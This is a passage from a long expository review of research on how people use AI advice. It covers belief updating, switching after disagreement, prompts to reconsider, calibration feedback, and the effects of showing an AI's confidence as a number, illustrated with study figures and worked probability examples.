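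Individuals varied more than the averages suggest. Kovach and colleagues estimate that the flexible version of Bayes' rule describes about a third of participants better than a version of the 50% rule that allows each person a different threshold. Thirty-two participants never changed their beliefs.

The researchers gave half the participants the AI's accuracy figures, with a reminder in every round. These participants revised their beliefs much as the others did and were no more accurate. Afterwards, the two groups' average estimates of the AI's accuracy were 68% and 67%. Simply telling people how often an AI is right may therefore do little to bring them closer to the ideal reasoner, at least when they make 160 quick judgments.

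Even participants who knew the figures could not work out a single correct answer. To apply Bayes' rule, they would have needed to know the AI's accuracy on photographs like the one in view, because the same face might lead both them and the AI to err. Kovach and colleagues show that if nothing is known about how their errors overlap, almost any change of belief can be consistent with Bayes' rule. The exception is a belief of exactly 0% or 100%, which no evidence should change. Participants often moved from the ends of the scale, although someone who drags a slider to 100% may only mean "very sure".

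### Why agreement raised confidence in only one experiment

Agreement from the AI raised users' confidence by almost a full point in the symptom checker experiment, but hardly at all in the age judgment experiment. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this.

The symptom checker explained why the symptoms fitted a diagnosis, so a participant who had already chosen that diagnosis might reasonably have become more confident because of the reasons alone. "More likely Over 21" comes with no reasons, so it adds nothing for someone who already thinks so and takes the words literally.

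The response formats also differed. Participants in the symptom-checker experiment had to choose a diagnosis and rate their confidence again on every case. Kovach and colleagues' participants could submit the same probability, and a message in each round reminded them that they didn't have to change it. They typically submitted their final belief about seven seconds after the photograph appeared, so they may have left the number unchanged more because revising it didn't seem worth the effort than because they felt no surer. Neither experiment varied these features, so this explanation remains a guess.

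### Why switch rates differ

According to the ideal reasoner's rule, how often people switch should depend on how sure they are and how accurate they think the AI is. *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change of mind* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of both. Fourteen people each judged 576 times which of two patches of moving dots was drifting closer to the vertical. Each time, they said whether they were sure, then saw a partner's answer and could keep or change their own. The researchers described the partner as a machine in half the blocks and as a human in the other half, but programmed both to be equally accurate.

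When the partner disagreed, people switched 54% of the time if they thought it was a machine and 35% if they thought it was human. Confidence made an even bigger difference:

| Initial answer | Switched when sure | Switched when not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 15% | 61% |
| Wrong | 23% | 65% |

Among people who felt equally sure, those who were wrong switched answers only slightly more often than those who were right. Apart from their confidence, they had little information about whether they were right. Their confidence was useful, since they were sure of 67% of their right answers and 42% of their wrong ones.

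Switching more often improved accuracy here. The partner was right 90% of the time on average, while the participants' initial answers were right 76% of the time. Their final answers were right 87% of the time with the "machine" and 82% with the "human". Even the initial answers they were sure of were right only about 83% of the time, so an ideal reasoner who knew these figures would usually have switched from those too when the partner disagreed.

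The participants did not know the figures. Rémi Sanchez suggested to Dolan (2025), in *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, that they may have assumed a machine would be better at the task. They said they were sure of slightly fewer answers in the machine blocks (59%) than in the other blocks (63%). But they rated their confidence only once, before seeing the partner's answer, so the difference is an effect of expecting a machine's opinion. The experiment can't show how confidence changes after disagreement. With only 14 participants, the size of the difference is also uncertain.

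In the age experiment too, participants who thought the AI was more accurate moved further towards its recommendation, and those who were more confident in their own judgment moved less. But Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, who mainly compared a human-like voice with a machine-like one, found no difference in how often people switched. Participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy but no more competent. If people switch because they expect the advice to be right, a pleasant voice that seems no more competent should have little effect.

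The task affects how much reason people have to doubt the AI's advice. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing between diagnoses from a list of symptoms, and participants' initial confidence averaged only about 4.4 out of 7. The AI then explained its choice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, people who saw no explanations switched in only about 30% of disagreements.

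Researchers also produce disagreements in different ways. An AI that is right 80% of the time will disagree most often when the person is wrong. In the example of 100 questions, it disagreed with 20% of the woman's right answers and 80% of her wrong ones, which is why it was right in most of their disagreements. When scripted advice disagrees on half the cases whatever the person has chosen, a disagreement is no evidence that the person is wrong. A switch rate of 45.7% could be too high or too low for a real symptom checker, depending on how often the checker is right when it disagrees with the patient.

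## What happens when people are asked to think again

An AI's disagreement can give someone a good reason to change their mind because it is evidence about the case, whereas a reconsideration prompt such as "Are you sure?" adds no evidence. If the prompt changes someone's confidence, it does so by making them go over what they already know or by making them suspect that something is wrong.

### What counts as a prompt to think again

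Researchers have tried several ways of making people reconsider, and most of them do more than prompt.

| Intervention | What the person does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons against one's answer | Lists reasons why the answer could be wrong | Nothing new |
| Betting | Decides how much to stake on the answer | A cost for being wrong |
| Feedback on past calibration | Answers practice questions, then sees how well confidence matched accuracy | The person's own record and the answers to the practice questions |
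| Forced wait | Waits before seeing the advice or before answering | Time |
| Answering first | Commits to an answer before seeing the advice | Nothing until the advice appears |
| AI counterargument | Reads an AI's case against the answer | Arguments, and perhaps facts, that the person had not considered |

Of these methods, only asking people to list reasons against their answer prompts them to reconsider without changing anything else. Feedback and counterarguments add information, and betting changes what is at stake. A waiting period gives people time to think but doesn't ask them to. People who answer first do so before they have any advice to reconsider.

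Once someone has seen advice, it also matters which answer the prompt is about. If a person and an AI disagree on a question with two options, a reason against the person's answer is a reason for the AI's. So asking "Why might you be wrong?" should push people towards the AI's answer, and asking "Why might the AI be wrong?" should push them away from it.

### Sure but wrong, unsure but right

Ma and colleagues ran three experiments on whether better-calibrated people make better use of AI advice. They first sorted individual answers by confidence (high or low) and correctness. Confidence matches correctness when someone is sure and right, or unsure and wrong. A wrong answer given with high confidence is overconfident, and a right answer given with low confidence is underconfident.

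When the AI disagrees, a person who is right but unsure may accept wrong advice, while a person who is wrong but confident may reject correct advice. The AI's confidence can also fail to match its correctness, which makes it even harder to decide whether to follow its advice.

In the first experiment, 94 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, saw an AI's prediction, and made a final decision. They made more final errors on cases where their initial confidence did not match their correctness. People with a larger calibration error also had higher rates of over-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and under-reliance (0.40).

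These correlations may partly reflect skill. Ma and colleagues used the traditional definitions, which ignore the initial answer. Someone who is bad at predicting incomes will make more errors of both kinds, and will also have a larger calibration error if she is as confident as everyone else.

Good calibration doesn't remove mismatches between confidence and correctness either. The AI in these experiments was well calibrated, since it was right on six of the ten cases where its confidence averaged 60% and on nine of the ten where it averaged 90%. But 7 of the 20 cases were still mismatches, because the AI was unsure but right on six and sure but wrong on one. To have fewer mismatches, it would have needed better discrimination between its right and wrong answers.

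### Listing reasons against one's answer

The second experiment compared three interventions, without any AI advice. Ma and colleagues had 241 people make ten income predictions with no intervention and then 20 more in one of four groups. Before rating their confidence in each prediction, people in one group had to argue against it by naming the features of the profile that might favour the opposite prediction and the most likely reason their own might be wrong.

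People who argued against themselves were more accurate and had a lower calibration error than the control group, which only predicted and rated their confidence. But the experimenters did not report average confidence, so it is unclear whether the exercise made people less sure. The shares of overconfident and underconfident answers did not differ reliably between groups.

Calibration may have improved only because accuracy did. People in this group quickly learned that they would have to argue against each prediction, so they may have thought harder before making it. In that case, the benefit came more from better first answers than from reconsidering them.

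People who did the exercise found it more mentally demanding and complex than the other groups found their tasks, and they tended to like it less. They also rated their own confidence as less appropriate than the control group rated theirs, even though the control group was the worst calibrated of the four. Users may therefore be wrong about whether a prompt has improved their judgment.

### Betting on the answer

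A second group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. They started with 200 coins, worth a dollar in total, and won the amount they bet if they were right or lost it if they were wrong. They were more accurate than the control group but not reliably better calibrated. Ma and colleagues suggest that the possible loss of coins may not have motivated them enough.

The betting rule has another weakness. If someone bets b coins and has a probability p of being right, her expected winnings are

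b × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 50%, and it grows with each extra coin bet. A person who wants to win as much as possible should therefore bet all ten coins whether she is 55% or 95% sure, so she has no reason to work out how sure she is.

A fee that rises with the size of the bet would fix this. If betting b coins cost b²/20 coins, the best bet for someone with confidence p would be 10 × (2p − 1) coins, which is two coins at 60% confidence and eight at 90%. Nobody seems to have tried such a rule in these income predictions, so the result doesn't rule out that betting can improve calibration. Money can change how people use AI, as it did in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

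### Showing people their own record

The last group in the second experiment made 20 extra predictions as practice. After each one, they saw the right answer and a label showing whether their confidence had matched it. At the end, they saw a summary of their average confidence and accuracy, with a chart comparing the two at different confidence levels. When they made the main predictions without feedback, they were more accurate and better calibrated than the control group, and they did not find the task more demanding.

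Ma and colleagues chose this feedback for their third experiment, the only one of the three to combine an intervention with AI advice. Fifty-seven people went through the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then made 20 initial predictions, saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and made final decisions. The AI was right 75% of the time.

The people who had received feedback were better calibrated before they saw the advice. Their initial and final answers were both more accurate than the other group's. They under-relied on the advice less, but their over-reliance did not fall reliably.

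They had probably not become better at using the advice. Their initial answers were already 78% correct, and their final answers were not reliably better. Higher initial accuracy also lowers the measured rate of under-reliance, because people who start with the right answer rarely abandon it when the AI agrees. Ma and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and found no reliable difference in the accuracy of the final answers.

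When people disagreed with the AI, feedback made them more likely to choose the answer of the more confident of the two. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness and increased them when it didn't. Following the more confident party is still sensible if both are well calibrated, because matches should then outnumber mismatches, as they did here by 13 to 7.

People who went through the feedback session had seen the correct income for 20 more profiles than people who hadn't, so they may have learned more about incomes as well as about their own confidence. Adding a comparison group that saw the same 20 answers but no information about calibration would separate these two effects.

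### When feedback didn't help

Cau and Spano (2025) used nearly the same feedback in *Beyond Awareness* but got different results. In a first study of 128 people, 91% had an average confidence more than five percentage points above their accuracy. Only one person was underconfident by that much.

In their second study, 159 people received feedback on 20 income predictions and then made 20 more without it. A third of them worked alone in the second part. Their accuracy went from 62.3% to 60.4%, and their calibration error stayed at 0.19. Another third answered first and then saw an AI's prediction and its confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.3%, and their calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.09. (The rest used a system that adapted to their confidence.)

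Cau and Spano conclude that feedback alone was not enough. This doesn't directly contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared people with and without feedback on the same cases. Everyone in Cau and Spano's study got feedback, and the two sets of 20 cases were different. The participants who worked alone might have done worse on the second set without any feedback. They might also have learned what they could during the first set, and so shown no further improvement on the second.

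The improvement among people with the AI can be explained by their copying it rather than by better judgment. In the second part, their calibration error fell from 0.16 before they saw the advice to 0.09 afterwards. The more often they agreed with the AI, the lower their error was (a correlation of −0.54). Cau and Spano chose their cases so that the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, as Ma and colleagues had done. Anyone who copied both its answers and its confidence would therefore have looked almost perfectly calibrated, even without assessing the cases themselves.

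The feedback had classed 49 participants in this group as overconfident, and 88% of their final answers matched the AI's. They gave the wrong answer on 86% of the cases that the AI got wrong. Their group was still less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. These figures could therefore support describing them as either well calibrated or heavily over-reliant.

Feedback can also be about how people use an AI. In the fractions experiment, Maier and colleagues gave some participants short summaries after practice problems, with headings such as "How you used the assistant" and "Something to notice". A bar showed how much of the working the participant had done and how much the chatbot had done. People who got this feedback left less of the work to the chatbot, but their discrimination did not reliably improve. There was little reason to expect it to, because the summaries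 did not compare people's confidence with their accuracy.

### People who like to think

If more thinking improved calibration, people who enjoy thinking might already be better calibrated. Cau and Spano tested this with two questionnaires. One measured need for cognition, which is how much a person likes mentally demanding activities. The other measured actively open-minded thinking, which is the tendency to consider other people's opinions and evidence against a favoured belief.

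People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, estimated their own accuracy about seven percentage points higher than people with a low need for cognition did. However, they were no more accurate and no better calibrated.

Open-minded thinkers were somewhat more accurate in the second part of the study. They also agreed with the AI more often and were less likely to reject its right answers. But they may also have accepted more of its wrong answers (p = .053), and their calibration was not reliably better. Being open to advice is useful when the advice is usually right, as this AI's was. These results compare different kinds of people, so they can't show what would happen if a prompt made someone think more carefully or open-mindedly.

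### Slowing people down

Designers often call such interventions cognitive forcing functions, meaning steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make the person reason about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have this purpose.

The study usually cited on AI advice is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people over-relied on AI less when they were forced to engage than when they were simply shown explanations. Later papers differ on how the experiment made people engage. According to *An Experimental Comparison*, people had to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong. Cau and Spano cite it for designs in which people answered first or had to request the advice. If Cau and Spano's description is right, both steps came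 before the advice appeared, so the experiment provides little evidence about prompts to reconsider it.

Later tests of answering first have been less encouraging. Cau and Spano list several in which it raised accuracy mainly because people agreed with the AI more, including when it was wrong, and they found the same pattern themselves. By contrast, Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it only in some cases reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often. There is no good evidence in either case that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

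Simply making people wait may not get them to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers collected people's comments about waiting for a chatbot to reply. Only 3.6% of the comments described the delay as useful for reflecting or planning, while 45% described it as having little or no effect and another 31% attributed it to the AI's thinking. A wait meant to make users more critical could therefore make the advice seem more carefully considered.

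Studies of time pressure offer indirect evidence, because removing a deadline is different from imposing a wait. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed tissue images with AI advice. On average, they moved 48% of the way towards the advice without time pressure and 54% with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which reports very similar figures from what may be the same experiment, found almost no difference in confidence (3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it). Time can therefore affect how much people rely on advice while barely changing their confidence.

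In the age-judgment experiment, by contrast, people who took longer after the advice changed their beliefs more. Kovach and colleagues warn against concluding that the extra time caused the change, because people who have decided to change an answer need longer to move the slider.

Few studies report how much time extra thought takes. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people took about 41 seconds per decision when they saw only a recommendation and 57 seconds, or 39% longer, when they also had evidence to read. Writing out reasons against one's answer could easily take longer than that, and someone who makes hundreds of decisions a day would have to do it every time.

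### When an AI argues against the answer

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested a much more forceful intervention. They asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about two moral dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

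Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person in a dilemma, then rated their confidence in that judgment. The experimenter reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it from five perspectives. The participants read the argument aloud and judged the dilemma again.

| | Switch dilemma | Footbridge dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults who reversed their judgment | 23% | 32% |
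| Older adults who reversed their judgment | 39% | 41% |
| Everyone | 32% | 37% |

The age difference in reversals was not statistically significant (p = .08), but older adults' ratings moved significantly further in the switch dilemma. Older adults with lower scores on an intelligence test were more likely to reverse their judgment in the footbridge dilemma. 84% of the younger adults had used a chatbot before, compared with only 12% of the older adults.

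Lower initial confidence predicted reversal in the switch dilemma but not in the footbridge dilemma. In both, people who found the dilemma harder were more likely to reverse their judgment. Trust in AI and experience with chatbots didn't predict reversal in either dilemma. Older adults changed more than younger adults in the switch dilemma even though they had been more confident at the start (3.70 against 2.86 out of 5), so differences in confidence can't explain the age difference.

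Tamura and colleagues had no group that judged the dilemmas twice without reading a counterargument, so it is unclear how many reversals the arguments caused. A move from 3 to 4 on the scale counts as a reversal, and some people near the middle would probably have crossed it anyway. The experiment also had no group that read the same arguments from a human. Participants were not asked for their confidence again, so it is unknown whether those who kept their judgment became less sure of it.

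The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so a reversal might be a thoughtful change of mind or just giving in to a fluent argument. On factual questions, the effect on accuracy would depend on how much more often people reversed wrong answers than right ones. Suppose people get 60% of two-option questions right, and an AI argues against every answer. If they reverse a third of their answers, whether right or wrong, they lose 20 percentage points from right answers and gain about 13 from wrong ones, so their accuracy falls to about 53%. To break even, they would have to reverse wrong answers at one and a half times the rate of right ones.

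Participants also learned only at the end that the researchers had prepared an argument against whichever answer they chose. Until then, they could have taken the video as a sign that the AI thought they were wrong. Someone who knew that the AI would argue against any answer would have had only the arguments to consider.

### Choosing to challenge the AI

Some people challenge an AI without being asked. In an April 2026 study of 1,923 people, Baldeo found that those who edited or challenged AI output reported more confidence in their own reasoning. This association does not establish that challenging an AI makes people more confident, or that interfaces should encourage it.

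The association could easily run the other way, because people who are already confident are more willing to disagree with an AI. In the visual puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people gave their confidence before seeing the AI's prediction, so their confidence could not have resulted from challenging it. When the prediction differed from their answer, they adopted it 82% of the time if they had chosen the lowest of five confidence levels and 36% of the time if they had chosen the highest.

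Baldeo's result also concerns what people reported about their reasoning in general, which is different from calibration. People who challenge an AI might be more confident because they reason better, or they might be overconfident and reject good advice. Telling these apart requires knowing whether their answers were right.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) raises the further concern that professionals who rely on an AI tool's reflective questions may stop asking themselves those questions. If the tool then changed, they would have neither its questions nor the habit of asking their own. This concern is so far untested. A trial could test it by removing the prompts after some weeks and comparing people's calibration with that of colleagues who never had them.

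### How a prompt could change confidence

Few experiments isolate the effect of asking people to reconsider after AI advice. Ma and colleagues tested reasons and bets without AI advice, and gave feedback before the advice. Tamura and colleagues supplied arguments but did not measure confidence afterwards. Colombatto and colleagues describe using self-confidence calibration to improve reliance as relatively underexplored. Predictions about how a simple "think again" affects confidence in a final answer therefore still rest largely on theory, and they differ depending on the mechanism.

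Suppose a woman has given 20 final answers, each with 70% confidence. Twelve are right and eight are wrong, so she is overconfident by 10 points and her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. She then has to think again about each answer. She keeps them all, but her confidence may change:

| Effect of the prompt | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Average overconfidence | AUC |
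|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 10 points | 0.5 |
| She rehearses her reasons | 80% | 80% | 20 points | 0.5 |
| She looks for counterexamples | 65% | 55% | 1 point | 0.75 |
| She takes the prompt as a hint of error | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |

When people go over their reasons for an answer again, they become more confident because the case for it feels more familiar or more complete. If they can do this equally well for right and wrong answers, they only become more overconfident. If right answers came with better reasons, people's confidence in those answers would rise more, which would improve their discrimination between right and wrong answers.

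Looking for counterexamples should lower her confidence mainly in wrong answers, because those have more counterexamples to find. In the table, she finds a serious objection to six of her eight wrong answers and three of her twelve right ones, and lowers her confidence in those nine to 50%. She could reasonably become more confident in an answer if she searched hard and found no objections. But if she can invent an objection to anything, her confidence in every answer will fall, and the search won't help her distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

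A hint of error, such as the question "Are you sure?", lowers a user's confidence even when she finds nothing wrong with the answer. She may reason that nobody would ask this about a right answer. Average confidence falls by 10 points after a hint and by 9 when users look for counterexamples, but the hint doesn't improve discrimination, which is how well users' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

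If a user's average confidence stays the same after she is asked to think again, she may have ignored the prompt, considered it and found nothing new, or become surer of some answers and less sure of others.

The earlier experiments without AI offer little evidence that prompts to reconsider generally lower confidence. Students in Fujisaki and colleagues' study became more confident even when they had to assume they had made an error, and listing alternative diagnoses hardly changed medical students' confidence. When people receive AI advice, the advice itself can also affect whether they reconsider. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that people slow down when an AI disagrees with them. A prompt may add little for someone who is already reconsidering, and may matter more when the AI has agreed with a wrong answer and the person has no other reason to look again.

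Whether a hint of error is misleading depends on when the prompt appears. If it follows every answer, it says nothing about any of them. But suppose an interface shows "Are you sure?" after 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and a user who knows this is rightly 70% sure of an answer. If the prompt appears, her confidence should fall to 44%:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44

If no prompt appears, her confidence should rise to 82%. This kind of selective prompt isn't a pure reconsideration prompt, because both its presence and its absence are evidence about the answer. Users who don't know what triggers the prompt can't tell how much their confidence should change.

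## Showing the AI's confidence as a number

When a prompt appears only after some answers, users have to guess what triggered it. An interface can instead show the AI's own estimate of how likely its advice is to be right, such as "Chicago, 80% confident". Many systems that sort cases into categories already produce such a number with every answer, so displaying it takes developers little extra work.

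The argument for showing it is that people should follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are, and the number tells them when that is. This works only if four premises hold:

1. The number tracks correctness, so advice with a high number is right more often than advice with a low one.
2. Users read the number correctly.
3. Users compare it with a sound estimate of their own chances, which they formed independently of the AI's number.
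4. Users act on the comparison.

### Why a less accurate AI can help more

Suppose a person answers 70% of questions correctly and can get advice from one of two AIs. The constant AI shows 80% confidence on every question and is right 80% of the time. The variable AI shows 95% confidence on half the questions, where it is right 95% of the time, and 55% on the other half, where it is right 55% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the variable AI is less accurate overall, at 75%.

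With the constant AI, the person's best policy is to follow it every time, for an accuracy of 80%. With the variable AI, she should follow it when it shows 95% and otherwise keep her own answer:

½ × 95% + ½ × 70% = 82.5%

She does better with the less accurate AI because she can use its confidence to tell when to ignore it. Its AUC is about 0.77, compared with 0.5 for the constant AI. A buyer who compared only accuracy, or only accuracy and calibration, would choose the wrong AI.

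The example assumes that she is right 70% of the time on both halves of the questions. But questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. If she were right on 80% of the questions where the variable AI is confident and 60% of the others, she would be right on only 77.5% overall with its help. The variable AI is the better choice only if she is right on more than 65% of the questions where its confidence is low.

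*Beyond Accuracy* gives a general formula for the benefit. It assumes that the person is equally likely to be right on every question and knows how likely that is:

accuracy with advice = c × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(c) − logit(a)] / d − d/2

Here c is the person's accuracy, a is the AI's accuracy, and d is the separation, in standard deviations, between the AI's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The first part of the sum covers questions where the AI's confidence is too low for its answer to be worth following, and the second covers the right answers that the person takes from the AI.

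The same paper tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, and then saw the right answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs. The last column of the table applies the formula to an ideal user who is right 55% of the time, the participants' average before advice.

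| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four AIs that were right 66% of the time. People also came close to the ideal user. They could slightly exceed it because they were surer of some answers than others, which the formula doesn't account for. So all four premises can hold at once, at least when people see the right answer after every question.

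An AUC of 0.99 is extreme, since it means that the AI's confidence identifies nearly all its mistakes. If the task had only two options, developers could correct most of those mistakes by reversing every low-confidence answer. Discrimination also doesn't improve the answers of someone who can only guess. A patient who knows nothing about skin cancer has no better answer of her own when the AI's confidence is low, so the more accurate AI is better for her, though she could still treat low confidence as a reason to see a doctor.

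Accuracy and discrimination tend to go together in real systems, but not perfectly. *Beyond Accuracy* reports a correlation of 0.84 between the two on a reading test, across 102 versions of older open language models such as Llama 2.

### When the number is too high or too low

An AI's confidence can also be consistently too high or too low, which users could correct for if they noticed. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested whether they do, each with 126 people. Participants decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and percentage confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

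In the first experiment, people did ten practice tasks without learning the right answers. Afterward, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognized it as such. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice tasks whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also showed participants the right answer after each practice task and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three quarters of the participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognised what was wrong with it. Everyone then did 30 more tasks without feedback.

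| Average displayed confidence | Advice adopted, no warning | Advice adopted, with warning and feedback | Accuracy gain, no warning | Accuracy gain, with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without a warning, people took the numbers at face value. They followed the overconfident AI too often when it was wrong and the underconfident AI too rarely when it was right. Both groups gained only about 60% as much accuracy as people with the calibrated AI.

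The warning and feedback reduced over-reliance on the overconfident AI but increased under-reliance on it, and accuracy hardly changed. People should have lowered their estimate of the chance that each answer was correct by about ten points. Instead, they adopted the overconfident AI's advice less often than people adopted the calibrated AI's, although the two AIs were equally accurate. The warning should have made people rely more on the underconfident AI, but the increase was not statistically reliable.

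Part of the overreaction may come from the wording. The researchers illustrated overconfidence with an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who subtracted those 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would conclude that it was right 60% of the time. People working alone were right 65% of the time, so it would then be sensible to ignore the AI. The feedback should have corrected this impression, but ten practice tasks may have been too few. Li and colleagues suggest instead that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

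The researchers also recruited people separately for the two experiments, so the comparison between them is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. The comparisons within each experiment don't have this problem.

### Labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice with its confidence labelled high, medium or low, and answered again. The AI was right on half the puzzles, compared with about 26% for unaided people in a pilot study.

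On eight puzzles the label was helpful, because the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven it was misleading, because the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had the medium label. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones.

When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they mostly accepted advice labeled high-confidence and mostly rejected advice labeled low-confidence. They also gave up right answers for wrong advice more often when the label was high. So participants used the labels as intended, which led to mistakes when the labels were wrong.

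Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated" and the misleading ones "miscalibrated", but they apply these words to single answers. Even a well-calibrated AI sometimes gives a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. Only better discrimination would make such cases rarer. The 18-point difference is therefore better evidence for the value of discrimination than of adjusting an AI's average confidence.

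Each puzzle also had the same advice and label for every participant, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. People may have found it easier to recognise a right answer, or to resist a wrong one, on some puzzles than on others.

Participants rated advice with helpful labels as slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09 out of 4). The researchers suggest that people sensed the labels were misleading without being told. But the ratings depended much more on whether the label showed high or low confidence, averaging 2.48 for high and 1.87 for low. A company that wanted satisfied users would therefore have a reason to make its AI look confident.

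### Learning what the number means

People may learn to correct a misleading number if they see enough outcomes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people, who each completed 50 short trials. Participants saw an animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour was most common, and its confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. Every colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

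The AI was right half the time in every group. Its confidence scores were about right on average for one group, too high for a second, and too low for a third. For a fourth group they were reversed, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| Scores | Judged correctly, trials 1–10 | Judged correctly, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
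| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder to learn to use. Among people shown reversed scores, 44% were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. They had stopped believing the score but had not learned to read it backwards, so they largely ignored it.

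Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model, in which people convert the displayed confidence into their own estimate that the AI is right:

logit(estimate) = b + w × logit(displayed confidence)

The number b measures general trust in the AI, and w measures how much weight a person gives to differences in its confidence. On average, people began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so they took a displayed 50% to mean about 65%. After each trial, the model changes both numbers in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. By the last trial, people took a displayed 50% to mean about 13% if their AI was overconfident and about 92% if it was underconfident.

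These participants corrected errors that almost nobody would miss. An ideal observer could have used the scores to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time, and participants got feedback immediately. In the photograph experiments, the AI's confidence was off by only ten points and was much less informative about any single answer. *Learning to Trust* also leaves out the third premise, because participants had no answer of their own to weigh against the AI's.

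### When users borrow the AI's confidence

A person deciding whether to follow an AI that shows 80% confidence needs to compare that number with her own chances of being right. If seeing the AI's numbers changes her estimate of her own chances, the comparison becomes less useful.

The main evidence that people's confidence moves towards the AI's comes from an income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues. Participants worked alone in the first stage, with an AI in the second, and alone again in the third. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence also averaged 80%. Without its help, participants were right about 64% of the time.

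During the second stage, people still rated their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction for that case. Even so, the gap between their average confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations. When they worked alone again, the gap was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The effect was similar whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched.

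Moving towards the AI's confidence made calibration worse for most people, because 201 of the 270 participants were already overconfident in the second stage but less confident than the AI. It helped the 25 who were more confident than the AI. The other 44 were underconfident, so a small move towards the AI's confidence helped them too, but a large one could make them overconfident. The AI's confidence matched its own accuracy, but it was too high for people who were right 64% of the time.

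In Li and colleagues' study, half the participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's than the other participants' did, and once the AI was gone, it was no longer reliably closer to the AI's than at the start. Participants without feedback kept most of the change. The researchers conclude that feedback lets people base their confidence on their own results.

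An invented example shows how the change could reduce accuracy. Suppose an AI shows 90% confidence on half its answers and 70% on the rest, and its accuracy matches those figures. A woman is right 64% of the time on both halves. If her confidence is also 64%, she will always follow the AI and be right 80% of the time. If her confidence drifts up to 75%, she will keep her own answer whenever the AI shows 70%, and her accuracy will fall to 77%.

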